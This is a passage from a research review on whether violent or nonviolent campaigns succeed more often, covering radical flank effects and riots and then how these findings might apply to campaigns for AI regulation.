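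Chenoweth and Stephan tried to deal with the problem by using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect a movement's chances of success only by influencing which method it chooses. Dworschak objects that their instruments included how democratic and how powerful the state was. Both could easily affect a campaign's chances directly, so the method does not solve the problem here.

Dworschak also estimated how the result would change if the analysis had overlooked a factor that mattered as much as a campaign's aims, such as whether it wanted secession or a new government. A campaign's potential support might well matter that much. Even without the adjustment for crowd size, the estimated advantage of nonviolence fell just short of statistical significance in one version and well short in the other, though it remained positive in both.

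Studying movements that changed their methods might help test the finding, but there are few of them. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean (2022) report in *Going, going, gone?* that only 31 of 251 mass campaigns in one version of NAVCO switched. And those that did may have switched because their circumstances had changed, as Ryckman's work on failing movements suggests.

This objection weakens the claim that nonviolence causes success more than any other. The effect it describes could account for a large part of the gap, and none of these studies estimates how much would remain if movements with equal potential support used different methods. However, it offers little encouragement to advocates of violence. Dahl and colleagues conclude that a small separatist group with a rural base is unlikely to improve its prospects by giving up arms, and that a nonviolent movement is unlikely to become more effective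 by taking them up. Both conclusions come from a model that assumes movements judge their own chances well, which real movements may not do.

### Riots in "nonviolent" campaigns

The original data counted some campaigns with riots as nonviolent, so *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (Anisin, 2020) puts campaigns with unarmed violence into separate classes, including one for riots and similar acts and another for unarmed violence in response to state violence. It also adds nineteenth-century campaigns and others that the original list had missed.

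| Type of campaign in Anisin's data | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Nonviolent | 48% |
| Unarmed violence | 61% |
| Reactive unarmed violence | 60% |
| Fully violent | 30% |

Even after Anisin's recoding, strictly nonviolent campaigns were about 1.6 times as likely to succeed as fully violent ones, which succeeded only 30 percent of the time. Anisin remarks that nonviolence does worse than a coin toss, but armed struggle is the more relevant comparison because movements can choose it. If the three unarmed classes are combined, their success rate must lie between 48 and 61 percent, which is 1.6 to 2 times the armed rate. The recoding leaves most of the original gap between armed and unarmed campaigns in place, but it challenges the belief that unarmed campaigns win because they avoid rioting.

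Other critics reject the categories "violent" and "nonviolent". The sociologist Benjamin Case argues that riots fit neither. Shon Meckfessel, whose 2016 book Brian Martin discusses in *Riots and resistance*, also doubts that the distinction is valid, and defends property destruction during riots as long as nobody is physically hurt.

Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, accept that the two categories, violent and nonviolent, are crude, and add that guerrillas also use nonviolent methods, such as land distribution, to win support. They doubt that Anisin's categories are better. Anisin classed the 1991–1993 uprising in Madagascar as unarmed violence, although news reports mentioned rock-throwing at only about three of its 147 events (2 percent). Anisin also counted attacks with petrol bombs and homemade grenades as unarmed. Anisin worked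 alone in classifying the campaigns, whereas Chenoweth and Stephan asked outside experts to review their decisions.

If a few thrown rocks can move a campaign into the unarmed-violence class, differences in campaign size can distort the comparison. A campaign with a million participants is more likely to win than one with a thousand, and also more likely to include someone who throws a rock and to have a reporter there who writes about it. Onken and colleagues suggest that riots may therefore accompany success without causing it. They quote the sociologist William Gamson, who wrote that violence is "more a symptom of success than a cause".

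Anisin replied in *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance* (2021), defending unarmed violence as a separate category and describing how it could help a campaign win. These explanations are plausible, but they are not evidence that riots caused the campaigns to succeed. The 13-point advantage over strictly nonviolent campaigns could reflect campaign size alone, and testing that requires closer studies of particular campaigns.

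Anisin found many violent campaigns in the nineteenth century, most of them successful, and no nonviolent ones. Onken and colleagues say Anisin overlooked Hungary's nonviolent campaign for autonomy from Austria. They also argue that governments and rebels were more evenly armed then, since both could obtain rifles, whereas machine guns, tanks and aircraft later gave governments a large advantage. This is a good reason not to use nineteenth-century victories to predict the chances of armed rebels today. It also means that the two-to-one ratio applies to a particular period of military technology, not to the two methods in general.

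### Did the two kinds of campaign face the same opponents?

The success rates of violent and nonviolent campaigns may not be comparable, because a strike in a capital city and an insurgency in distant mountains are very different contests. Armed campaigns might do worse because they face stronger governments. They also pursue different aims. Dahl and colleagues found only 13 nonviolent campaigns over territory in independent states, whereas territorial conflicts were more often violent. In the original data, though, differences in aims explain little of the gap in success rates.

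Gleditsch and colleagues tested whether violent and nonviolent campaigns faced different opponents. They studied national leaders from 1945 to 2006 and asked whether a campaign made a leader more likely to lose office in any way, including by resignation. This measure avoids arguments about whether a campaign achieved its goals. Both kinds of campaign made leaders more likely to lose office, and nonviolent campaigns raised the likelihood more.

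Gleditsch and colleagues describe the effects as differing by about two to one, but they were comparing coefficients on a logarithmic scale. After they adjusted for factors such as economic growth, the leader's age and the type of regime, leaders facing an armed campaign lost office at about 1.5 times the rate of leaders facing none. For nonviolent campaigns, the figure was about 2.2. The rate under nonviolent campaigns was therefore about 1.5 times the rate under armed ones, rather than twice.

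The researchers measured each leader's strength as the estimated probability of still being in office at the end of the year, leaving campaigns out of the calculation. The median was 0.841 for leaders who faced nonviolent campaigns and 0.838 for those who faced violent ones. On this measure, nonviolent movements did not pick weaker opponents, and adjusting for leaders' strength left the movements' advantage almost unchanged.

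The measure relies on economic and political statistics, so it could miss weaknesses that activists can see, such as a discontented army. It is still the most direct evidence available on this objection, and it suggests that differences between opponents explain little of the gap.

Removing a leader is also easier than changing a regime. Ne Win ruled Burma for 19 years despite many armed rebellions in its outlying regions, then resigned during the largely nonviolent uprising of 1988. Chenoweth had originally considered that uprising a defeat because the military stayed in power. Judging campaigns by whether a leader leaves office may also be unfair to armed separatists, who can win their own state without removing the leader of the old one. Gleditsch and colleagues did not adjust for campaigns' aims.

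They attribute much of the difference to the movements that use nonviolent tactics, and do not claim that the tactics themselves brought leaders down. These movements tend to have wider appeal and can disrupt the cities on which a government depends. A small group that adopts the same tactics without that support should not expect the same results.

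## Do armed wings and riots change the odds of a nonviolent uprising?

Researchers have not found that an armed wing generally helps a nonviolent uprising. Nonviolent campaigns have won less often when armed groups fought alongside them, but there are too few cases to rule out chance. Terrorist attacks have coincided with more concessions, but only where the nonviolent movement had a central leadership. Riots often precede democratic reform, though peaceful protests happening at the same time may explain much of that pattern.

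### Armed groups alongside nonviolent campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock studied the 106 nonviolent campaigns in the NAVCO data from 1900 to 2006. During 48 of them, an armed group was fighting the same opponent. The group had emerged from within the movement in 29 of these campaigns, and in the other 19 it was a separate force, such as a guerrilla army already at war in the countryside.

| Type of campaign | Succeeded | Total | Success rate |
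|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No violent flank | 35 | 58 | 60% |
| Any violent flank | 22 | 48 | 46% |
| Flank from inside the movement | 12 | 29 | 41% |
| Separate armed group | 10 | 19 | 53% |

(The published article prints the totals of 58 and 48 under each other's headings.)

The gap between 60 and 46 percent could be due to chance (p = 0.136). Given the margin of error, campaigns with flanks might do anywhere from 33 percentage points worse than the others to 4 points better.

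Chenoweth and Schock suggest that violence may do more damage when it comes from inside the movement. Campaigns with internal flanks did worst, and the gap between them and campaigns with no flank came closer to statistical significance (p = 0.094). But their suggestion depends on the difference between 41 and 53 percent, which comes from only 48 campaigns and could easily be due to chance.

Chenoweth and Schock also ran ten regressions, adjusting for different combinations of factors such as how democratic the country was and how many people took part. The estimated effect of a flank was negative in all ten, by 2 to 20 percentage points, but never statistically significant. They call these results suggestive because the sample is small. Even if flanks really did lower success rates by 14 points, a comparison of 106 campaigns would detect the effect only about one time in three. The lack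 of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that flanks are harmless.

Chenoweth and Schock found a clearer difference in participation. They report that campaigns with violent flanks averaged about 50,000 participants and those without about 100,000, after adjusting for the country's population. Their regression, which covers 61 campaigns, implies an even larger difference, with campaigns with flanks about a third of the size of the others. Bigger campaigns won more often, and the coefficients imply that a difference this large would lower a campaign's chance of success by 8 to 10 percentage points. When they compared campaigns of similar size, the remaining effect of a flank was only 2 or 3 points.

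This fits the idea that armed groups hurt campaigns mainly by frightening people away. But the data give only one peak figure for each campaign, so they cannot show whether the armed group or the small crowd came first. Harsh repression could also have caused both.

The comparison could also understate the harm. NAVCO classifies campaigns by their main method, so a movement whose armed wing took over may not be among the 106.

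### Burma, the Philippines and South Africa

Chenoweth and Schock looked more closely at four campaigns to see what the armed groups actually did.

**The Philippines, 1983–1986.** The murder of the opposition leader Benigno Aquino in 1983 set off mass protests against Marcos. The communist guerrillas already at war with the government probably made the democratic opposition look safer to wealthy and middle-class Filipinos, who feared a communist revolution. The United States shared this fear and built ties with the opposition before abandoning Marcos. But Marcos also used the guerrillas to justify repressing all his opponents. Chenoweth and Schock judge that these effects may have cancelled out. The clear separation between the two movements probably helped the protesters, because the Catholic Church could support them while criticising the guerrillas.

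In Burma in 1988, the military government crushed mass protests in the cities, citing the long-running ethnic and communist rebellions in the border regions to present the protests as a threat to national security. Burma was isolated, and none of the governments closest to it changed sides. Chenoweth and Schock rate the rebels' effect as weakly negative, partly because some young protesters left to join them. But those protesters left after the crackdown, so their departure cannot explain why the uprising failed.

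**South Africa, 1952–1961.** The African National Congress (ANC) began a campaign of civil disobedience in 1952, and its membership grew from about 7,000 to 100,000. Riots broke out that October. The organisers condemned them, but the government used them to justify harsher laws, and the ANC called off the campaign the following April. In 1960 police killed 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville, and the government banned the ANC, which then formed an armed wing. By 1964 the state had imprisoned the wing's commanders for life, and the ANC had little presence in the country for more than a decade.

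Chenoweth and Schock conclude that violence had a strongly negative effect in this period. The 1952 riots support that conclusion better than the armed wing does, because the government shot unarmed protesters and banned the ANC before the armed wing existed.

**South Africa, 1983–1994.** The United Democratic Front, a coalition of hundreds of organisations, organised strikes and boycotts with the trade unions. The ANC's armed wing continued its attacks, which were largely symbolic and aimed mostly at facilities rather than white civilians. Chenoweth and Schock think the armed wing helped slightly. It raised morale, its underground networks carried resources to protesters, and churches, white students and foreign governments could support the unarmed movement as an alternative to violence. Even so, the crisis came mainly from strikes and unrest in the townships. Scholars disagree about how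 much the armed struggle mattered, and nobody can test whether apartheid would have ended without it.

Chenoweth and Schock found no clear evidence in any of the four cases that armed groups protected unarmed protesters or created a crisis that moderates then resolved. In all four, the government repressed armed and unarmed opponents alike. But every case had a violent flank, so the comparison cannot show whether governments would have been gentler without one.

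### More repression, and sometimes more concessions

Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, used part of a later version of NAVCO to examine repression across many campaigns. Governments were more likely to repress campaigns that had a radical flank, and repressed them more severely. Mobilisation after the repression was also lower, but these campaigns did not necessarily make less progress overall.

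That combination is surprising if campaigns win because of large crowds. One possible explanation is that violence also gives governments a reason to make concessions, which offsets the smaller crowds.

Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, apply the idea of bargaining leverage to terrorism. A government that fears a wider war may offer the moderates a deal to try to isolate the attackers. The offer makes sense only if the moderates can stop their supporters from turning to violence, which is easier for a movement with central leadership and a clear chain of command.

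Belgioioso and colleagues tested the idea on nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006, treating each year of a campaign as a separate observation. They counted a year as having terrorism if groups with the same goals as the campaign carried out at least three attacks. They defined substantial gains as anything from policy changes or the opening of negotiations to complete success.

Campaigns made substantial gains in 46 percent of the years with terrorism and 36 percent of the years without it. After adjusting for factors such as repression and campaign size, Belgioioso and colleagues found that terrorism was associated with more gains only in campaigns with a central leadership. In other campaigns, the estimated effect was close to zero.

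The estimate for centrally led campaigns is hard to believe because it is so large. If such a campaign had a 20 percent chance of gains in a year without terrorism, the coefficients imply a chance of more than 80 percent in a year with it. Only 94 campaign-years had a central leadership. If terrorism was as common in those years as in the rest, the estimate depends on about 30 observations, some from the same campaign.

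The result also depends on how Belgioioso and colleagues measured violence. The pattern disappeared when they used riots instead of terrorist attacks. They had expected this because a riot does not show that anyone can organise a war. But the pattern also disappeared when they used NAVCO's broader indicator of a radical flank, which includes guerrilla attacks. This fits the theory less well, because guerrillas should frighten a government at least as much as a few terrorist attacks do.

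Their examples are mixed too. In Albania in late 1990, attackers killed police officers and damaged public buildings. Moderates founded the Democratic Party and condemned the violence. The Communist leader, Ramiz Alia, then met them, dismissed five members of the politburo and promised multi-party elections. Alia had warned that the country might fall into anarchy, so he probably made these concessions partly out of fear of escalation. But the violence looks more like rioting than organised terrorism, and Communist governments had already fallen elsewhere in eastern Europe.

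In Thailand, Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra called new elections in February 2006, a month after attacks on government targets. He said that "ill-intentioned people" were trying to turn the protests violent. That fits the theory, but large, peaceful rallies were also demanding his resignation.

An armed group can take over a weakly led movement, as happened in Sri Lanka. Moderate Tamil parties failed to organise an effective nonviolent campaign in the 1970s, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, an armed separatist group, displaced them. The war that followed lasted decades and ended in a decisive government victory.

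Belgioioso and colleagues do not recommend that moderates encourage violence, which they argue would normally harm a nonviolent campaign more than help it. They found no mainstream organisation in their data that had organised or colluded with terrorists. *Hierarchy and Central Leadership Help Nonviolent Campaigns Prevail When Fringe Terrorism Occurs*, a summary for general readers by Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch, adds that such violence often undermines campaigns by scaring away potential supporters.

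### Do riots bring reform?

Kadivar and Ketchley examined whether political reform becomes more likely after riots. They used monthly counts of protest events, which software had extracted from Reuters reports, for 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004. They counted a liberalisation when a country's score on Polity, a scale of democracy from −10 to 10, rose by at least three points, which happened 88 times.

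A one-standard-deviation increase in riots was associated with an 8 percent higher rate of liberalisation the following month. The figure was 13 percent for property damage and graffiti. The association was at least as strong for picketing and marches, at 15 percent. Riots did not make moves away from democracy significantly more likely, but the data included only 20 such moves, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

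Riots and peaceful protests tend to happen in the same months, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Kadivar and Ketchley included both unarmed violence and nonviolent protest in one model, reported in a footnote, both estimates were still positive, but the one for unarmed violence was no longer significant (p = 0.24). Their event data also don't show whether a riot was directed against the government, and they include football riots and prison uprisings.

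Kadivar and Ketchley also read news reports about the 82 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2010. Unarmed violence occurred in 30 of them, about 70 percent of those that involved unarmed mass protest. Riots clearly do not doom a movement, but the list contains no failed uprisings, so it cannot show whether riots improve a movement's chances.

Egypt in 2011 provides better evidence that unarmed violence can help. Residents burned between a quarter and a third of the country's police stations, and the police withdrew from the streets. In the following weeks, fewer protesters died and the crowds grew. In provinces where nobody attacked the police, the security forces stayed and kept repressing protests. This comparison within one country is more informative than the worldwide averages, although the provinces where people attacked the police may have differed in other ways. The gains did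 not last, because the army seized power in 2013.

Abbs and Gleditsch (2020), in *Ticked off, but scared off?*, found that riots make it harder to build a nonviolent movement. They first studied 166 new nonviolent campaigns across 170 countries. Before they adjusted for other factors, each additional riot was associated with 11 percent higher odds of a campaign beginning the next year. Once they adjusted for earlier peaceful protests and other factors, each riot was associated with 8 percent lower odds. Riots had seemed to help only because they tend to occur when protest is already growing.

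A month-by-month study of 40 campaigns in Africa and Central America between 1990 and 2013 found that campaigns were more likely to end after riots. The study's explanation is that riots scare participants away. But a campaign can also end because it has won, so this result alone does not show that riots made campaigns fail.

In one of their examples, peaceful protests against price rises in Mozambique in 2008 had begun to spread to other cities when they turned into riots. The riots shut down the capital and made the nonviolent protesters lose momentum. When protests and riots returned in 2010 and 2012, the police were better prepared and suppressed them faster.

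Both articles cite Serbia's uprising of 2000 as evidence, but for opposite conclusions. Abbs and Gleditsch praise the discipline of Otpor, the student-led movement against President Slobodan Milošević, which persuaded football hooligans to stay away from its protests. Kadivar and Ketchley point out that stone-throwing crowds occupied parliament and set fire to the state television station in the final days. Both accounts are accurate, because an organisation can keep its own members peaceful without controlling everyone who joins an uprising.

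In a more recent study, *Violence, what is it good for?*, Onursal, Hobbs and Wells (2024) examined protests in 119 countries from 1990 to 2019 and found that governments accommodated protesters more often in years with more riots. The strength of this relationship depended on how democratic the country was. They argue that repeated riots win concessions by wearing down a government's resources and its will to resist. But years with many riots are likely to have many peaceful protests too, so this pattern may have the same explanation as the one Abbs and Gleditsch found.

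None of these datasets extends beyond 2019, so they do not cover Bangladesh in 2024 or Nepal in 2025, where governments fell amid mass protests, arson and deadly clashes. Two quick victories cannot settle whether riots change the odds, but they are further evidence that an uprising can win despite riots.

### How far do definitions explain the disagreement?

In the 2023 review of this research, Chenoweth concluded that organised armed violence appears to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances of success, while unarmed violence has more ambiguous effects. Chenoweth and Schock counted only armed groups, so the 60 percent success rate they found for campaigns without one covers even campaigns with months of rioting. Their results are therefore compatible with Kadivar and Ketchley's, and with the high success rates Anisin found for campaigns with unarmed violence.

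Studies also differ in what they count as success. Chenoweth and Schock treated partial concessions as failure. Kadivar and Ketchley counted reforms that could leave a country well short of democracy, and Onursal and colleagues counted any accommodation by the government. Violence might win a quick concession and still make complete victory less likely.

This does not explain the finding on terrorism, because Belgioioso and colleagues got similar results when they counted only complete success. Perhaps armed groups help centrally led movements and harm others, which would produce the weak average effect that Chenoweth and Schock found. But the estimate rests on too few cases to be convincing unless other data confirm it.

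The disagreement about riots is also about more than definitions. Riots may shrink a movement, as Abbs and Gleditsch found, while still pushing the government towards reform. But once the researchers took peaceful protest into account, the apparent benefit of riots became statistically insignificant in Kadivar and Ketchley's data and reversed in Abbs and Gleditsch's. The most likely explanation for most of the pattern is that riots and success are both more common in large movements, as Onken and colleagues suggested for Anisin's results. Egypt's case suggests that riots sometimes help directly, when they stop the police from attacking an already large crowd.

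## Does evidence from uprisings apply to policy campaigns such as AI regulation?

The findings on uprisings apply only loosely to campaigns for a new law. Stephan and Chenoweth left major social and economic campaigns, such as the American civil rights and populist movements, out of their 2008 dataset. Their finding that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones is therefore not direct evidence about policy campaigns.

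The violent campaigns in their data are especially unlike policy campaigns. Most were wars in which rebels hoped to defeat an army or hold territory, which is not a way to pass an AI law. Violence in a policy campaign usually means riots, property damage or isolated attacks.

Some of the reasons nonviolent uprisings succeed might still apply to policy campaigns. A campaign for AI regulation is a useful case for checking each reason. Such a campaign might seek a licensing system for the most capable models or a ban on building them.

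### What would replace strikes, defections and the fall of a ruler?

Refusing to cooperate can work in a policy campaign if the target cannot easily replace the people who refuse. In 1937, nearly 400,000 American workers took part in 477 sit-down strikes, in which they stopped work but stayed inside the workplace. They were seeking concessions from their employers rather than a new government. The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* says the tactic worked because the strikers could halt production without destroying anything and employers could not bring in strikebreakers.

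Staff at an AI company could also refuse to build a system, or resign. Losing researchers with rare skills would hurt the company. But a colleague or a rival company may finish the work. Staff will also lose leverage if AI systems take over more of the research.

Users probably have less power than staff, because each provides a tiny share of a company's revenue. A boycott may affect the company's reputation more than its revenue. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) describes a Rainforest Action Network campaign against the retailer Staples, whose suppliers were causing deforestation in Indonesia. After protests and a boycott, Staples chose to work with the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund. Radicals can evidently give moderates leverage over companies as well as governments.

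Competition makes noncooperation less effective. An uprising has one government to defeat, but a campaign that stops one AI company leaves its rivals free to continue, and a national law does not bind companies abroad. A company may still support rules that restrain its competitors, and a rival state may sign a treaty if it fears the same danger, but each has a reason to wait for the others to stop first.

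Loyalty shifts also matter less. Campaigners for an AI law do not need to win over soldiers, so the closest equivalent is a legislator or official who changes sides. Switching sides is much safer for a legislator than for a soldier, but it also achieves less. A mutiny can bring down a government in a day, while a campaign for a law needs a majority and may have to defend the law after the next election.

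Legislators respond partly to what they think voters will do, and protest can influence that in either direction. Stanford GSB's *How Protests Can Swing Elections* (2018) summarises a study by Soule and Gillion of congressional elections from 1960 to 1990, in which liberal protests encouraged Democratic challengers to run but conservative protests did not do the same for Republicans. *Civil Rights Protests and Election Outcomes*, by Anderson and colleagues, found that the nonviolent protests of the 1968 Poor People's Campaign reduced the Democratic vote in the South but may have increased it in the West. A large crowd may impress legislators, but they can ignore it if most voters disagree with it or care more about something else, so the 3.5 percent rule has no equivalent in policy campaigns.

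Policy campaigns have some options that uprisings usually lack. A few people with a lawyer can delay a project without mass support, as opponents of American hydroelectric plants have done by challenging licences in court. Data centres need local permits, so residents could try to challenge those in a similar way. But a company that fails to get a permit in one town may build in another, and courts can strike down a law that campaigners have won.

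Backfire is less likely in a democracy. Campaigners for AI regulation are more likely to face arrest, a lawsuit or indifference than gunfire, and indifference does not provoke outrage. A company that punished an employee for warning the public might provoke some outrage, but probably much less than a massacre would.

Finally, policy campaigns rarely have a single moment of victory. The Townsend movement, which began in 1934, wanted the United States government to pay $200 a month to everyone aged 60 or over. It never got this, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935. The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s failed to halt the arms race but helped push President Ronald Reagan into arms control negotiations. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a full success only if it achieved its stated aim, so neither movement would qualify.

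A policy campaign also cannot count on the late rush of supporters and defectors that an uprising attracts when the government seems about to fall. An AI law would have to get through committees, votes and court cases and then be enforced for years, and its opponents could recover at any stage.

### Could workers win a ban on advanced AI?

Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that workers' movements may be the most effective way to protect humanity from AI. They are responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested that preventing AI accidents might increase the danger, because a frightening accident could persuade the world to ban risky research. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that accidents are unpredictable and that companies can dismiss them as fixable glitches. There may also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it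 is powerful enough to do irreparable harm.

They think that mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. If AI quickly replaced workers in many countries, unions and threatened small businesses would share a reason to oppose it. Labour movements may also be better at coordinating across borders than AI safety organisations, which consist of a small elite. Together they might force governments to sign and enforce a global ban.

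The argument depends on job losses being sudden. If they were gradual, new jobs would appear, governments would offer small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that in the short run campaigners might support faster automation and oppose policies that cushion its effects, such as a universal basic income.

They call this strategy ethically dubious, though less so than allowing accidents, because society normally lets firms replace workers with machines. They acknowledge that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise international tension and increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. It would also be hard to lead a workers' revolt after doing nothing to prevent automation. They suggest that some people could speed up automation while others organise the opposition,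 but concede that the plan might be self-defeating if it became public.

Sterri and Skjelbred are right that the threat to jobs could give millions of people a reason to care about AI, and wide participation is the best-supported explanation for nonviolent success. But strikes work because employers need the strikers. Workers whom AI has already replaced cannot strike, so they would have to rely on votes and street protests. Workers have the most leverage before automation, when Sterri and Skjelbred think a coalition is hardest to build, although they allow that workers might act earlier if they expected to lose their jobs.

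Workers might also settle for something other than a ban on research, such as compensation or limits on the use of AI at work. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that a ban on deployment alone would probably not stop companies from developing more dangerous systems. They cite the Luddite rebellion in early nineteenth-century England as one example of anger at automation, but the government crushed it and mechanisation continued.

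Another objection is that AI could become dangerous before it puts many people out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will stop paying for development unless companies first sell profitable products. That is plausible, but investors sometimes fund a technology for years because they expect profits later. The article makes a reasonable case that labour could become a powerful ally, but it does not compare labour campaigns with other kinds, so it cannot show that they are the most effective.

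### What happened to 53 American protest groups?

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) provides more direct evidence on policy campaigns. It covers 53 American groups, chosen at random from a list of hundreds, that challenged powerful opponents between 1800 and 1945. Fuller's *What Works?* (2005) reports that 49 percent of them won most or all of the new advantages they sought.

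*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) reports that groups that used violence succeeded more often than others, while groups that suffered violence succeeded less often. If repression usually backfired, the groups that suffered violence should have done better. But opponents may have attacked some groups because those groups were already weak. Using violence may likewise have been a symptom of success, as Gamson thought.

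Gamson also found that militants did not help less militant allies. This is a separate question from whether violent groups won anything for themselves, as when a union fights strikebreakers and wins a pay rise. Fuller lists the presence of radicals as an advantage for a movement, but relies on Haines's study of the civil rights movement. Chenoweth and Schock note that most research on positive radical flank effects concerns American movements, so Gamson's result is a reason for caution about generalising from the civil rights movement, the best-known case.

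Other researchers have reanalysed Gamson's data, with conflicting results. Steedly and Foley found that being willing to use sanctions against opponents still contributed to success, but less than having allies, avoiding internal splits or pursuing limited goals. Jack Goldstone found that neither tactics nor organisation made any difference, and that groups tended to succeed during national crises. Critics also objected that the sample was small, that it contained many trade unions, and that one group's success could depend on another's.

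Studies of strikes disagree as well. Taft and Ross concluded that violence almost always harmed unions in the United States, and Snyder and Kelly found that violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 succeeded less often than peaceful ones. Shorter and Tilly found the opposite in France.

The most consistent finding in Gamson's data is that groups that wanted to displace their opponent did worse than groups that wanted it to change its behaviour. Later analyses mostly confirmed this. For example, revolutionary groups in the United States failed, while unions that sought concessions had some success. A licensing law would leave AI companies in business, but a ban on advanced AI might end the main business of some of them. Those companies might then resist as strongly as if campaigners were trying to displace them.

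### Antiwar protest and votes in Congress

In *The War at Home* (2002), the sociologists McAdam and Su compared New York Times reports of protests against the Vietnam War with congressional votes on the war between 1965 and 1973. When protests involved violence by demonstrators or property damage, Congress voted more favourably to the peace movement but acted more slowly. Large demonstrations led Congress to vote more often but less favourably to the movement.

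A movement can win a larger share of votes in Congress and still win fewer in total if Congress votes less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress would normally vote ten times a year on the war and the peace movement would win four of those votes. If violence raised the movement's success rate to 60 percent but reduced the number of votes to five, the movement would win only three.

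It is also unclear whether violence changed anyone's mind. Congressional leaders may have avoided controversial votes during violent periods and held only those the peace movement was likely to win anyway. Events in Vietnam could also have influenced both protesters and Congress. McAdam and Su describe their results as mixed. They tested whether protest works by threatening disorder, signalling public opinion or changing it, and none of these explanations fitted well.

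Fuller adds that police repression of antiwar demonstrators had the same effect as large demonstrations, increasing the number of votes in Congress but reducing the share that favoured peace. This is weak evidence at best that repression backfires. Repression may have made the war more urgent for Congress without making legislators more sympathetic to the protesters.

### When protest delayed a dam and when it speeded one up

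The effect of radical tactics may depend on who makes the decision. Fuller describes research by Cress and Snow on organisations of homeless people in American cities. Some succeeded by using disruption when they had allies on the city council, while others succeeded without disruption in cities that already had an agency for homelessness. Tactics made no difference for organisations that had both advantages.

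Grandy and Hiatt tested a similar idea using 778 licence applications for American hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. The federal regulator issues the licences, but states can delay or block them by withholding water-quality approval. Environmental groups opposed many of the plants. Grandy and Hiatt treated protests as radical tactics and formal objections as moderate ones. Twelve percent of the applications faced both at some point.

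They then divided the cases by state regulators' discretion, meaning their freedom to interpret and apply the law. They measured this using state laws that protect private property and so restrict environmental regulators. The figures below show the extra effect of facing protests and objections together, after adjusting for the amount of each.

| | High discretion | Low discretion |
|---|---:|---:|
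| Applications | 592 | 187 |
| Change in time to approval | 90% longer | 33% shorter |
| Change from the average wait of 1,695 days | +1,526 days | −560 days |

Across all the applications, the estimated effect was a delay of about a third, which was not statistically significant. This average combined two large effects in opposite directions.

Grandy and Hiatt explain the delay under high discretion as follows:

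1. The regulator is free to choose, so the public can blame it for the decision.
2. Protests threaten its reputation for competence and fairness.
3. The protesters often want it to reject the plant completely, which makes them difficult to negotiate with.
4. The moderates ask for something the regulator can grant, such as better protection for the river. Agreeing to their demands delays the licence but may end the criticism.

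Under low discretion, the same combination has the opposite effect:

1. Legislators have already decided most of what the regulator must do, so it can blame them when people protest.
2. The activists are a small part of the electorate, so legislators have little to fear from them.
3. Legislators can use the protests to portray the whole movement as extremist.
4. The formal objections then carry less weight. These objections delayed licences when made without protests, so discrediting them speeds up approval.

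The explanation for the delay is convincing, but the one for the faster approvals is incomplete. If the law dictates how a regulator must treat objections, it is not clear why a legislator's low opinion of the objectors should matter. Grandy and Hiatt did not measure the regulators' fear of criticism or the stigma that legislators attached to the movement, so they cannot confirm either explanation.

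The statistical result is better supported than the explanation for it. Grandy and Hiatt found the same pattern when they measured discretion by the number of state agencies involved, assuming that each agency has less freedom when more agencies share the decision. The pattern also held after they adjusted for permanent differences between states. However, activists did not choose their targets at random, and a slow application gives people more time to organise both protests and objections. That could exaggerate the delay under high discretion, though it would not explain the faster approvals under low discretion. The low-discretion estimate may also depend on few cases. If 12 percent of those 187 applications faced both tactics, only about 22 did.

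For AI, the result suggests that the wording of a law could change how protest affects regulators. If a regulator had wide discretion to decide which models are too dangerous, protests might make it more willing to satisfy moderates. If the law instead required approval of any model that passed a fixed list of tests, the regulator could tell protesters to complain to the legislature. But the radicals in this study were mostly protesters, so the findings do not show what property destruction or violence would do. The main result was also delay rather than rejection, as regulators had approved 88 percent of the applications by the end of the study and 7 percent were still waiting.

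Campaigners who want a new AI law have to persuade legislators before any regulator can apply it. Grandy and Hiatt expect legislators to be less responsive to radical tactics than regulators with wide discretion, but they mention two possible exceptions. Protests may help put an issue on the agenda early in policymaking. Legislators might also be more receptive after a disaster, if they intervened to discipline a regulator that had neglected its duty.

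## What did militancy and riots do to the American struggle for racial equality?

In the 1960s, peaceful protest probably won white votes for the Democrats, the party more sympathetic to civil rights, while riots probably lost them votes. But outside funding for moderate Black organisations grew as other parts of the movement became more radical. These findings are compatible because a small number of donors can give more while many more voters turn away. Research on the Los Angeles riot of 1992 and the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 has also found some gains.

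### Did radicals bring money to the moderates?

The belief that radicals help moderates owes much to Haines, who collected income figures for seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. Morgan lists them in Haines's order, from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

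Haines counted only outside income, such as government funds and gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations and companies. The moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957. The movement's total income rose sharply in the 1960s, but SNCC and CORE received less after 1965, as they became more militant. Haines concluded that white donors supported groups like the NAACP, which they had once considered radical, because the new alternatives alarmed them.

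The timing only partly fits this explanation. The moderates' income began to rise three years before SNCC existed, so something else must explain the early growth, perhaps publicity for peaceful protests. The later years fit better, although new federal anti-poverty programmes could also have increased the government's share of the money. Some donors may have moved their gifts from SNCC to the Urban League, which would still be a positive radical flank effect but would not increase the movement's total funding.

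The figures are also incomplete. Morgan reports that 46 percent of the outside income was estimated or missing. Morgan also objects that Haines left the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims out of the income data while treating them as important radicals. This omission matters less, because the test depends on what the moderates received.

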